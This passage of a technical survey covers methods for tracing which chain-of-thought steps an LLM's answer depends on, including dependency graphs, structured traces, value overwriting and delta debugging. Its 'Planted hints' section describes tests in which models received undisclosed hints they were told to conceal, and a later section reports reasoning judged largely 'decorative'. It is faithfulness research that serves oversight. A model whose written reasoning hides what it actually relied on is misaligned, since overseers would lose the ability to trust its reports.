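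Other methods classify the links between pairs of steps. Banfi and colleagues have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct label every pair in a trace as one of six types: inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none. The model also rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three types. In a support link, the later step requires the earlier one. A context link is helpful but removable, and a restatement link joins a step to one that repeats it.

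In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample five traces for the same question and build a graph from each. An arrow's weight in one trace is 0.7 times the model's stated confidence plus 0.3 times the word overlap between the two steps. They average this weight over the five traces, counting zero wherever the arrow is missing, and drop arrows that average below 0.3. An arrow that has a weight of 0.9 wherever it appears is therefore dropped if it appears in only one trace (an average of 0.18) but kept if it appears in two (0.36).

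Ling and colleagues then have a model write a new trace from the combined graph, and this improved accuracy on logic and mathematics questions. Averaging across runs is less suitable for explaining a single answer, because a step that mattered in one run may be absent from the other four.

Rating the strength and confidence of each dependence makes it possible to ignore weak ones, but the ratings are a reader's opinion of how much one piece of text depends on another. They don't measure how much the model's behavior would change if the second piece were removed.

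### Walking back from the answer

For the pen trace, a reader might draw up these lists:

```
S1:      uses nothing
S2:      uses S1
S3:      uses nothing
S4:      uses S2
S5:      uses S2, S4
Answer:  uses S4
```

Following the lists back from the answer gives the familiar slice of S4, S2 and S1.

S3 has no links, so it falls outside the slice. S5 uses two earlier steps, but no later step uses its result, so it falls outside the slice too. A graph that records only which results each step uses doesn't show S5's role as a control.

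The omission matters more when a check fails. Suppose the model had written:

- S4: 36 − 8 = 26.
- S5: Check: 26 + 8 = 34, which is wrong.
- S6: 36 − 8 = 28.
- Answer: 28.

S6 takes its 36 from S2, so the slice is now S1, S2 and S6. It leaves out the failed check, S5, although without that check the model would probably have answered 26. Weiser's rule for branches would keep S5, since it decided whether S6 happened. Applying that rule to a trace would require an arrow from S5 to S6, but the instructions of Liu and colleagues don't allow one, because S6 can be derived without S5.

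One of their own examples has the same gap. The question gives a function that satisfies f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for every real number x, and asks for f(0). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 answered in five steps:

| Step | Content | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Sets x = 0, giving 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0 | Nothing |
| S2 | Sets x = 1, giving 2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1 | Nothing |
| S3 | Sets x = 2 | Nothing |
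| S4 | Sets x = −1 | Nothing |
| S5 | Combines two equations to get f(0) = −1/4 | S1, S2 |

The answer uses S5, so the slice is S1, S2 and S5. It omits S3 and S4, whose substitutions did not contribute to the answer. The choice of unit affects this slice too. Within S5, the model tried x = 1/2 and gave up, and the slice keeps this dead end because it is in the same step as the solution. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to explore the unused substitutions further, it added a sixth step that checked −1/4 against the other equations. DeepSeek V4 Pro classified that check as off the path.

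### Uses of trace graphs

Most of the work on trace graphs in 2026 aimed to make reasoning shorter. Li and colleagues measured how much of a trace the model could have skipped. GPT-5 labels each step by its function, such as inference, verification or correction, and fixed rules determine most of the arrows between steps. Each step normally has an arrow to the next. If a step confirms an earlier result, an extra arrow skips the confirming step, and if it rejects one, an extra arrow skips the rejected part. A program lists the paths from the start of the trace to each correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 checks whether the steps on a path are enough to derive the answer, and the first path that passes is the shortest effective path.

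An arrow in this graph means that one step can follow another, not that the later step uses the earlier one's result. So the two unused substitutions in the f(0) example would stay on the path unless GPT-5 labeled them as exploration or irrelevant. A rule removes successful checks like S5. The method also searches only for paths to a correct answer, so it can't show where a wrong answer came from.

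Li and colleagues applied the method to 21 models and 896 questions. The share of steps off the shortest effective path ranged from 33% for Gemini-3-Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. These shares are difficult to compare across models because the steps differed in length, averaging about 390 tokens for Gemini-3-Pro and about 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Closed models may also look concise because their developers return summaries of the reasoning.

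Yuan and colleagues used graphs to remove unnecessary checking from training data. Their graph has progress nodes, which advance the solution, and review nodes, which check or restate earlier work. They delete a review node if fewer than two later nodes depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This cut the average trace from 27.8 nodes to 15.6. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the pruned traces, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 8,134 tokens to 4,660 on average, while its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The last round included a direct penalty for length, so the saving can't be attributed to the graphs alone.

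The pruning rule treats successful and failed checks in much the same way. Under the instructions for building the graph, a new attempt attaches to earlier results that still hold. In the pen trace with the failed check, S6 would therefore attach to S2, and S5 might have no nodes after it. If so, the rule would delete S5, the check that led to the correction.

Zhou and colleagues give each step a share of credit instead of deciding whether it is in or out. The answer starts with a credit of 1. Each node then divides its credit among the steps it uses, in proportion to the weights of the arrows:

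```
credit(i) = sum, over every later node j that uses i, of
            credit(j) × weight(i→j) / total weight of arrows into j
```

Support arrows have the most weight, context arrows have less, and restatement arrows have none. If all the arrows in the lists above are support arrows, S4, S2 and S1 each receive a credit of 1, and S3 and S5 receive none. If a reader then adds a context arrow from S5 to the answer, with half the weight of a support arrow, the answer passes two thirds of its credit to S4 and one third to S5. S5 divides its third equally between S2 and S4. S4 ends with 5/6, S5 with 1/3, and S2 and S1 still with 1. A check such as S5 can therefore receive credit, provided that the model labeling the arrows identifies its role.

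A wrong step can receive full credit if later steps depend heavily on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the credit with a second score, the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when the step is added. This second score resembles the advantage used by Du and colleagues but needs no rollouts. The combined score determines how strongly reinforcement learning encourages or discourages each step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with step scores was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate on four sets of mathematics problems, and used 8% to 31% fewer tokens, than the same model trained without them.

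Banfi and colleagues instead tested whether the shape of a graph reveals a wrong answer. They trained a graph neural network, a model that takes graphs as input, to predict whether a trace ended correctly. The network receives the links and their types but none of the text. On graduate-level science questions, it was right for 64.8% to 70.5% of traces, depending on the model that wrote them. An earlier method that arranges traces as trees scored 1.8 to 2.5 points lower. The network was much worse at spotting individual steps with false content, which is unsurprising because its input didn't include the content.

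They also examined which nodes the network relied on. For correct traces, these were mostly planning steps in the first quarter, while for incorrect traces they were steps in the middle that combined several lines of reasoning. As Banfi and colleagues point out, this explains the network's predictions rather than the language model's reasoning. A planning step can be a good predictor of a correct answer even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

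### Checks on the arrows

Researchers have mainly checked these graphs by testing whether different models, or repeated runs, produce the same one. Liu and colleagues gave the same traces and instructions to DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they compared two models' graphs, on average 87% to 91% of the arrows found in either graph were in both. Banfi and colleagues report 85.3% agreement among model judges on a sample of 95 arrows. Li and colleagues ran their procedure three times, and each stage was more than 92% consistent.

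Yuan and colleagues had people examine 100 nodes. The labels "progress" and "review" were mostly right, and 85% of the nodes contained a single step, but the reviewers didn't check the arrows between nodes. The training gains that Yuan, Zhou and their colleagues found are at best indirect evidence that the arrows are correct, because a rough graph might be good enough to shorten traces and still be wrong about which steps a particular answer used.

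Agreement doesn't measure how accurately people or models identify dependences, and it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. All these readers also worked from the text, so even a perfect reading would give the dependences in the written argument, which may differ from those in the model that wrote it.

### Comparing the graph with the model's predictions

Liu and colleagues measured that difference. They kept each step as written and recorded how strongly the model predicted each of its words when given the question with all the earlier steps, the question with only the step's support, and the question alone. They compared the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical.

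```
D1 = divergence( all earlier steps,  support only )
D2 = divergence( support only,       no earlier steps )

share outside the support = D1 / (D1 + D2)
```

They call the sum of D1 and D2 predictive dependence. For S4 in the pen trace, D2 is large if seeing S2 makes "36 − 8 = 28" much easier to predict. D1 is close to zero if adding S1 and S3 then doesn't change how easy it is to predict. In one of their examples, the model finds the area of a circle, and in the third step it takes the radius from the equation in the second step. D1 for the third step is 3.8 and D2 is 25.0, so 13% of its predictive dependence lies outside the support. For the whole trace, the figure is 5%.

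The table shows average results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The last column covers only questions where the original trace had off-path steps.

| Questions | Outside the support, whole trace | Outside the support, final answer | Spent on off-path steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.7% | 3.1% | 35.6% |
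| Omni-MATH-2 | 19.7% | 2.9% | 30.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 5.5% | 55.3% |

According to the first column, about a fifth to a quarter of what the model took from its earlier steps came from steps that the graph doesn't list as support. Some of this could be hidden reasoning, but the measure counts every word of a step, so an earlier step can also contribute by introducing a symbol or phrase that makes a later step easier to predict. Part of the divergence may also come from the model having to read a trace with steps missing. When the model could write in its own format, the share on MATH was higher, at about 28% for the whole trace and 9% for the answer. The fixed format therefore seems to make traces look more faithful to their graphs than ordinary traces are.

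The final answer mostly follows its stated support, which is expected when the last step already contains the result. The model tended to be less certain about answers with a larger share outside the support. That share was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

The off-path column gives the share of all predictive dependence that went into writing the off-path steps, not how much the answer relied on them. In the f(0) example, S3 and S4 use no earlier results, yet they account for 32% of the trace's predictive dependence. The model could probably predict the wording of a third substitution after seeing two written out. The large percentages come from a selected group of traces, and the average across all the MATH traces, including those without off-path steps, was 8.4%.

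Liu and colleagues tested the off-path measure by changing the instructions. When they asked the model to avoid digressions, the off-path share on MATH fell from 35.6% to 17.7%. When they asked it to develop its earlier off-path steps, the share rose to 48.5%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the way the team selected traces exaggerates them. They chose the original traces because they had off-path steps, so almost any new set would probably have had fewer. In the test that asked for more off-path reasoning, they used only the new traces that had more text in off-path steps.

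### Planted hints

To test whether the measure detects hidden dependence, Liu and colleagues added private information to the question and told the model not to mention it. In one version, the model was told that an expert had confirmed its earlier answer. If the model relied on this, its answer should depend less on its written reasoning. The share outside the support for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH-2 and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The share for the whole trace didn't rise.

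Another version supplied an outline of the earlier solution, which should affect the whole trace. The share for the whole trace rose by 6.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by only 1.3 on MATH and 0.8 on Omni-MATH-2. When GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro drew the graphs for MATH, the rise was only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The confirmed answer had about the same effect with either model's graphs.

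In a third version, the expert rejected the earlier answer, and the team looked at cases where the model then changed it. For Qwen3-30B, most of the increases were small compared with their standard errors. For Ministral-3-8B on the Wikipedia questions, the share for the answer rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

These tests suggest that the measure responds to an undisclosed answer, and less reliably to an undisclosed outline. They don't show that it detects the hint itself, since D1 and D2 concern only the steps of the trace. If the hint stays visible during the measurement, the answer is easy to predict without any steps, so D2 shrinks and the share outside the support can rise even if D1 stays the same.

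### Removing the off-path steps

Deleting everything outside a slice tests it more directly. Liu and colleagues removed the off-path steps from each trace and had the model write its final answer again, for ten combinations of model and question set. In eight of them, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. Both exceptions were on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell by 3.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 1.3 for Ministral-3-8B. At least some answers there depended on text that was off the path in the graph.

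The other eight results are consistent with complete slices, but accuracy can stay the same even when the answers change. If, out of 1,000 answers, the deletion makes 30 correct ones wrong and 30 wrong ones correct, accuracy is unchanged even though 60 answers are different. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy either. To find out what an answer depended on, one would count how often the model still gives that answer after the deletion.

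Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each shortest effective path as connected text with the final answer hidden, then gave the text to the model that had written the trace. The model repeated its original answer 95.1% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of 1,000 problems eight times from the full trace and eight times from the pruned trace. Pruning lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 93.7%. It also lowered consistency, the chance that two answers picked at random from the same eight agree, from 99.6% to 90.7%. Individual answers therefore became less stable than the drop in accuracy alone would suggest.

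The test by Liu and colleagues also leaves the later steps unchanged, so it measures only the direct effect of the off-path steps on the answer. In the trace with the failed check, deleting S5 leaves the corrected S6 in place, so the model only has to copy 28 from it.

Finally, if the model could work out the answer from the question alone, accuracy would hold up whichever steps were kept. One way to check is to delete the same amount of text without using the graph and see whether accuracy falls. When Yuan and colleagues simply cut traces to the same length as their pruned ones, accuracy was 73.6%, about 20 points lower than with pruning. On those problems, the model often couldn't make up for the missing text, so it mattered which steps remained.

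## Having the model state what each step uses

Drawing a dependency graph from free text means guessing which earlier steps each step uses. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by having the model write its trace in a format that names the inputs and output of every step. The pen trace might then look like this:

```
S1: boxes  = read_number("boxes bought")    returns 3
S2: total  = multiply(boxes, 12)            returns 36
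S3: colour = guess_colour("pens")           returns "blue"
S4: left   = subtract(total, 8)             returns 28
S5: ok     = sum_matches(left, 8, total)    returns True
Answer: left
```

A short script can now find the slice (S1, S2 and S4) by following the names back from `left`, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. The slice still leaves out S5, because no later step takes `ok` as an input. To include such checks, the format would need a way to write "redo the subtraction if `ok` is false".

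The declared inputs also don't restrict what the model reads, since it still has the question and the whole trace in front of it.

### Program Trace Prompting

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, introduced an early version of this approach, called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt looks like a Python program with the code removed. For each kind of step, it gives a function name, the types of the inputs and output, and a one-line description. It also shows full traces for a few worked examples. The model then has to predict what the program would print for a new question, without running any code. In this format, the two calculations in the pen trace would be:

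```
Calling multiply(3, 12)...
...multiply returned 36
Calling subtract(36, 8)...
...subtract returned 28
```

The format records values rather than variable names. If two steps both returned 36, a script couldn't tell which of them the subtraction used.

Cohen and Cohen wrote prompts for the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language, logic and arithmetic problems. A Claude Sonnet model from June 2024 averaged 86.4% accuracy with these prompts, compared with 85.5% with ordinary prompts based on the same worked examples. The difference was statistically significant on five tasks.

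| Task | Ordinary prompt | Program trace |
|---|---|---|
| Putting adjectives in order | 85.8% | 97.9% |
| Closing nested brackets | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 73.7% | 87.9% |
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| Working out the order of objects | 96.3% | 87.9% |

More than 99% of the model's steps were well formed, and it never invented a function. Weaker models had more trouble with the format. On a sample of six tasks, all five open-weight models were less accurate with program traces, by about 3 to 13 percentage points.

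Named inputs also make some errors easier to find. Cohen and Cohen found that 78% of the traces with wrong answers contained a step with a clearly wrong output. In the other 22%, each step looked correct on its own but the sequence was wrong, most often because the model had copied a value from the wrong place. In one example, a step returns "soccer" as an athlete's sport, but a later step receives "rugby" as its input. A script could flag the mismatch because no earlier step returned "rugby" by itself.

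### Testing the declared inputs

The format also lets a researcher run one step alone by replacing the question at the end of the prompt with a single call, such as `subtract(36, 8)`. The model then sees the worked examples but not the rest of the current trace. For 16 kinds of step that a Python function could check, the model was right 91.0% of the time when it ran the step alone and 97.5% of the time when the step was part of a trace. The model may have used other parts of the trace to get the step right. The single-step prompt may also have confused the model, since it sometimes went on to write further steps.

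Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on the kind of step and its declared inputs:

```
P( output | step name, declared inputs )
    =  P( output | everything written so far )
```

They showed how badly this can fail with a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. One step compares the athlete's sport with the sport in which the described action occurs. They removed the athlete's sport from that step's declared inputs. A real function could not then make the comparison, but the model's accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the original version. The model was evidently still reading the athlete's sport from earlier in the trace. A slice based on the declared inputs would have omitted the step that identified that sport.

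They then ran the altered comparison alone, put its output back into the trace and had the model write the rest. The new output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time, but accuracy was 97.4%. The model often added a second comparison, this time with the full trace available, and the average trace grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have thought the comparison didn't matter.

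Their general test therefore compares the number of steps and the sequence of step names as well as accuracy. It also needs a control in which the model restarts from the same place with nothing altered, because stopping and restarting a trace can change what the model writes.

One of seven steps from algorithmic tasks depended on undeclared information, and another probably did. Results for three more were unclear because restarting alone may have changed the traces. Two of 25 steps from 12 language tasks depended on undeclared information, and one was unclear. Accuracy didn't reveal any of these cases. Cohen and Cohen conclude that undeclared inputs were rare in the language tasks, but note that the test can't prove a step has none. The algorithmic tests used only 30 questions per task, so they could easily have missed small effects.

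### Training and auditing structured models

The next year, a team that included both Cohens trained a model to write structured traces without the long prompt (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on traces that Claude models had written using Program Trace Prompting, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The traces look like Python, but a step can be something Python has no function for, such as finding a measurement in a doctor's notes.

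The team trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to reason in free text. Across ten benchmarks, the structured model averaged 59.9% and the free-text model 59.1%. The structured model did better on medical calculations that use a formula (83.6% against 75.9%) but worse on graduate-level science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). These differences may not be due to the format, because the free-text model learned partly from solutions supplied with the datasets rather than from traces written by Claude.

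The main purpose of the format was to make traces easier to audit. An audit is a short query that checks whether a trace follows the expected procedure. In one medical task, the model has to apply a list of rules that can each add points to a patient's score. One audit checks that the trace contains an evaluation step for every rule. 14% of traces failed this audit, and only 21% of those ended in a correct answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. Skipping a rule may have caused many of the wrong answers, but a confusing patient record could also lead a model to skip a rule and make other mistakes.

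In the formula task, 49% of traces failed an exact check of their arithmetic, but they reached the right answer about as often as the others (84% and 83%). The benchmark accepts answers within a certain tolerance, so small errors don't matter. An audit can find a faulty step, but it takes a separate test to establish whether the answer depends on that step.

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no handwritten rules. They built a statistical model of the usual order of step names and used it to find unusual traces. On the formula task, accuracy was 97% for the most typical third of traces and 72% for the least typical third. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rules task, the more typical traces were less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

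Later formats record dependencies differently. *DAG-Math* (2025) allows each step only one conclusion and links it to the earlier conclusions it follows from. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a model list the premises, assumptions and changed variables for each step. A language model then converts the trace into a form that software can check. This conversion brings back some of the interpretation that declared inputs were supposed to avoid.

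### Traces as probabilistic programs

In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues developed Copper, a small programming language that represents each step as a variable that is true with some probability. Dependencies between steps become "if" conditions. The program returns the answer if the steps it requires are true and raises an error otherwise.

One of their examples asks whether the members of The Police, a rock band, could perform lawful arrests. The trace has three steps:

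- The members were musicians (0.86).
- Only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96).
- The answer is therefore no (0.53).

The numbers are the probabilities that the language model gave to the text of each step. The answer requires all three steps, so Copper multiplies them:

```
P(answer is "no") = 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 ≈ 0.44
```

The program raises an error with the remaining probability, 0.56. Copper can also compute the answer's probability assuming a particular step is true, and the answer's sensitivity to each step, which is the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to the step's probability. Here the sensitivity is the product of the other two steps' probabilities, which gives 0.51, 0.46 and 0.83 for the three steps.

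In a Copper version of the pen trace, the remark about the colour would appear in none of the conditions for the answer, so its sensitivity would be exactly zero. Copper can also represent repeated steps. Suppose the model works out 3 × 12 = 36 twice, each calculation has a probability of 0.9, and the answer needs only one of them. If every other step is certain, then

```
P(answer)                     = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99
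sensitivity to either copy    = 1 − 0.9         = 0.1
sensitivity with only one copy                  = 1
```

Each copy has low sensitivity because the other can replace it, but the program also shows that the answer's probability is zero if both fail.

These results are exact for the program, but the program may be a poor model of the reasoning. It assumes that the declared dependencies are correct and that steps succeed or fail independently unless the program links them. A model that does the same multiplication twice could easily make the same mistake both times. Also, the probability of a step's text measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the statement is to be true.

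Multiplying probabilities also penalizes long arguments. Richardson and colleagues give the example of whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. The three steps for "no" have probabilities of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the two steps for "yes" have 0.921 and 0.92. The "no" steps have a slightly higher average, but their product is only 0.79, compared with 0.85 for "yes". Copper therefore lets users combine the scores in other ways, such as averaging them on a log-odds scale.

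The team is also using Copper to estimate the smallest change in the probabilities that would switch a trace's answer. Their case studies are still in progress, and they haven't reported accuracy results. All of these quantities describe the Copper program, so a sensitivity of 0.51 for a step doesn't predict what the language model would do if someone edited that step.

### Overwriting intermediate values

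A more direct test of whether a model uses a declared value is to replace the value and let the model continue. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on two tasks with fixed formats, long multiplication and finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The model needed the intermediate numbers, but it did about as well on multiplication when trained on traces without the words around them.

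They then changed one number in each trace, deleted everything after it and had the model finish the trace. In one multiplication, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model's next product correctly changed from 59,451 to 59,471. For products of two four-digit numbers, 7,383 of 9,999 edited traces ended in the answer the new value implied. The success rate was higher for the grid task.

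About half of the 2,616 failures involved shortcuts, usually in multiplications by 0 or 1. When calculating 7967 × 1000, the model used a changed carry to write the next digit but still gave the original product. It had apparently copied 7967 instead of assembling the product from the digits it had written. A slice based on the written steps would have included those digits even though the model didn't use them. Most of the other failures were other mistakes, such as adding the partial products incorrectly, which don't necessarily mean that the model ignored the new value.

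Zhu and colleagues tested one small model they had trained for these tasks, while Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve general models in *Breaking the Chain*. In one experiment, a model reads a short Python function, writes a trace of each variable's value as the function runs, and predicts the output. In another, it marks a chemistry answer against a checklist and adds up the points. The researchers then edited a value in the trace or an entry in the checklist and asked the model for the result again. The table shows how often the result matched what the model had written and how often it matched the edited version.

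| Model | Code: original trace | Code: edited trace | Chemistry: original checklist | Chemistry: edited checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66% | 27% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 74% | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 70% | 77% |

The largest Qwen model usually followed the edited checklist but rarely followed the edited code trace. The function and its input were still visible, so a capable model could work out the output without the trace. When the edit introduced an error, the model also had to ignore the edit to get the right output. The result therefore shows that the model didn't need the trace when it answered again, but it may have used the trace the first time.

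Somov and colleagues largely closed the gap by having the model pass the checklist or other structure to a tool, which computed the result. Like the interpreter of an ordinary program, the tool uses only the inputs it receives. However, this covers only the final stage, since the model can still use undeclared information when it fills in the checklist.

### The cost of a required format

Asking for a format doesn't guarantee that a model will use it while reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many reasoning models follow instructions in their final response but often ignore them in the reasoning trace. A model may therefore reason in free text and then list steps and inputs in its answer. Slicing that list would show the structure of the explanation, but the model might have reached the answer in another way. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem with the Qwen models by turning off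 their built-in reasoning.

Training can make a model use a format more reliably. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes models trained to divide their traces into blocks of scratch work, each followed by a short outcome. To create the training data, the researchers split existing traces at words such as "Wait" and had a larger model summarize each block, so the outcomes in that data were one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

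A fixed format can also change the reasoning and make traces look easier to slice than ordinary ones, as the numbered steps that Liu and colleagues required seemed to do. Most of the structured traces in these studies were short and orderly compared with those of modern reasoning models. Leng and colleagues' structured model solved 12.4% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while a model of similar size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long free-text traces solved 53.4%. The format probably wasn't the main reason for the gap, since Leng and colleagues' own free-text model solved only 12.1%. But long traces often include abandoned attempts and corrections, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't record why the model went back.

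## Deleting steps until the answer changes

Another way to find the steps an answer depends on is to delete part of a trace, have the model answer again and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't require working out what each step uses. One branch of program slicing works the same way, without a dependency graph.

### Observation-based slicing

An observation-based slicer first adds a line to the program that prints the variable of interest at the slicing criterion. It then runs the program on a set of tests and records the printed values. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, describe the loop that follows:

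1. Delete between one and four consecutive lines.
2. Compile and run what is left.
3. If the printed values are the same as before, keep the deletion. Otherwise, put the lines back.
4. Move on through the program, and start again from the top until no deletion works.

In the pen program, deleting line 1 causes a crash because line 2 needs `n`. Lines 2 and 4 have to stay for similar reasons. Deleting line 3 or line 5 still leaves 28 as the output, so the slicer removes both, and the slice is lines 1, 2, 4 and 6. The slicer can drop the assertion in line 5 without a theorem prover because it only deletes the line and checks that the output is the same.

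Like other dynamic slices, the result preserves the watched values only for the inputs in the tests. *The Impact of Program Reduction on Automated Program Repair* (Vidziunas, Binkley and Moonen, 2024) describes these slices as nearly minimal but slow to compute. Less accurate dynamic slicers can reduce the time from days to minutes.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging also deletes and reruns, but it starts with large pieces. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe an algorithm called ddmin, which takes a list of elements that together make a program fail. The elements can be lines of input, recent changes to the code or the statements that the program executed. The algorithm looks for a short list that still causes the failure:

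1. Split the list into two parts and test each part alone. If one still causes the failure, start again with that part.
2. If neither does, remove each part in turn and test the rest. If the rest still causes the failure, continue with it.
3. If that fails too, split the list into twice as many parts and test them in the same way.
4. Stop when each part is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

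The result is "1-minimal", meaning no single element can be removed. It may not be the shortest possible list, since removing two elements at once might still be possible. There can also be several minimal results, and *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (Lee, Riener and De Micheli, 2022) notes that a different order of deletions can lead to a smaller one.

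Cleve and Zeller had an 896-line web page that crashed a browser when printed, and ddmin found the one line responsible in 57 tests. They also used ddmin on execution traces, with a debugger that skipped chosen statements during a run. One program calculated the sum and product of the whole numbers from 0 to 5. The product is 0 once the program multiplies by 0. When they checked only the product, ddmin removed everything except one assignment and the final print statement. A dynamic slice would have kept all the multiplications, because each one uses the result of the one before.

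### The pen trace under ddmin

For a reasoning trace, the "failure" to preserve is the original answer, whether or not it is correct. The imaginary model from the comparison of definitions answers 28 in 40% of rollouts when given no steps or only S1, and in 95% when given only S2. A set of steps passes if the model, given only those steps, answers 28 in at least 90% of rollouts.

| Test | Steps kept | Passes? |
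|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1, S2 | Yes |
| 2 | S1 | No |
| 3 | S2 | Yes |

After three tests, only S2 is left. If the algorithm had started with the second half of the trace, it would have ended with S4 or S5, since both contain 28. All three results are 1-minimal, but none is the slice S1, S2 and S4. ddmin would return that slice if a script executed the structured version of the trace, because a script can't carry out a missing step. A language model can finish the calculation from several starting points, so ddmin finds one set of steps that is enough to reach the answer rather than the steps the model used.

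The algorithm also assumes that the failure disappears when the list is empty, so a researcher should test the empty trace before any other.

In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests for n elements. For a trace of 144 steps, that is

```
144² + 3 × 144 = 21,168 tests
```

With 50 rollouts per test to allow for randomness, the total is more than a million. The best case takes only about seven tests. Cleve and Zeller explain that the worst case becomes roughly proportional to n if every test has a clear result and no part of an insufficient set is ever sufficient. Traces can break the second condition. In the pen trace with the failed check, the model gets 26 in S4, finds the mistake in S5 and gets 28 in S6. Deleting S5 and S6 will probably make the model copy 26 from S4, but deleting S4 as well will probably return the answer to 28.

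Unclear results are also common when the pieces depend on each other. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a debugging program for the one that had broken it, and most combinations didn't produce a working program. The search took 470 tests, but only 97 when they grouped the changes by function. Grouping the sentences of a trace by calculation might also reduce the number of tests needed.

### Debugging prompts at Amazon

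Amazon engineers have used delta debugging on a model's input. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) put a unique marker around each sentence or paragraph and told the model to quote the marked segments it relied on. To test a subset of the segments, they started the model's response with only those quotations and had the model finish it. They repeated each test and counted the failure as present only if it occurred in more than a set number of runs.

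Delta debugging was tried on an internal system that compares contracts with stored data. The system kept reporting that matching account numbers were different. Its input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model quoted 21. Delta debugging reduced those 21 to three in 28 tests, compared with a worst case of 504. One of the three was an instruction that account numbers should "strictly match", which made no allowance for hyphens.

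Most of the reduction came from the model's own quotations, so the team checked their accuracy with questions about an invented family, which no model could answer without the text. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the 11 models.

| Model | Full text | Quoted segments removed | Only quoted segments | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 0% |
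| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 23.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nova Lite | 71.7% | 5.0% | 100% | 0% |

Removing random segments that the model hadn't quoted made little difference. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes answered correctly without the quoted segments because it found a longer route through the family tree. In another case where deletion helped, Nova Lite did much better with less text.

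These results are unusually clear because the deleted segments contained facts the model couldn't supply itself. But a model can often work out a deleted reasoning step again, since it wrote the step in the first place.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty tested individual sentences of reasoning from commercial and open-weight models in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?* (2026). They told each model to think step by step, then split its visible response into sentences. For closed models, the visible response is not the hidden trace. They gave the model the question and all but one of the sentences, and recorded whether its answer changed. In a second test, they gave it the question and only one sentence.

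The paper first covered 10 models and four tasks, and was then expanded to 16 models and six tasks. The DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini figures below appear only in the expanded version.

| Model | Task | Removals that changed the answer | Single sentences that gave the same answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.1% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | School mathematics | 8.8% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
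| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Judging whether a film review is positive | 37.1% | 60.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sorting news by topic | 75.8% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Sorting news by topic | 84.0% | 20.0% | 78.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models' reasoning is "decorative". They consider the objection that a model might have several valid routes to the answer, so that no single sentence is necessary. They reply that almost any one sentence was enough by itself to reach the answer, which suggests that the model wasn't combining information from different sentences.

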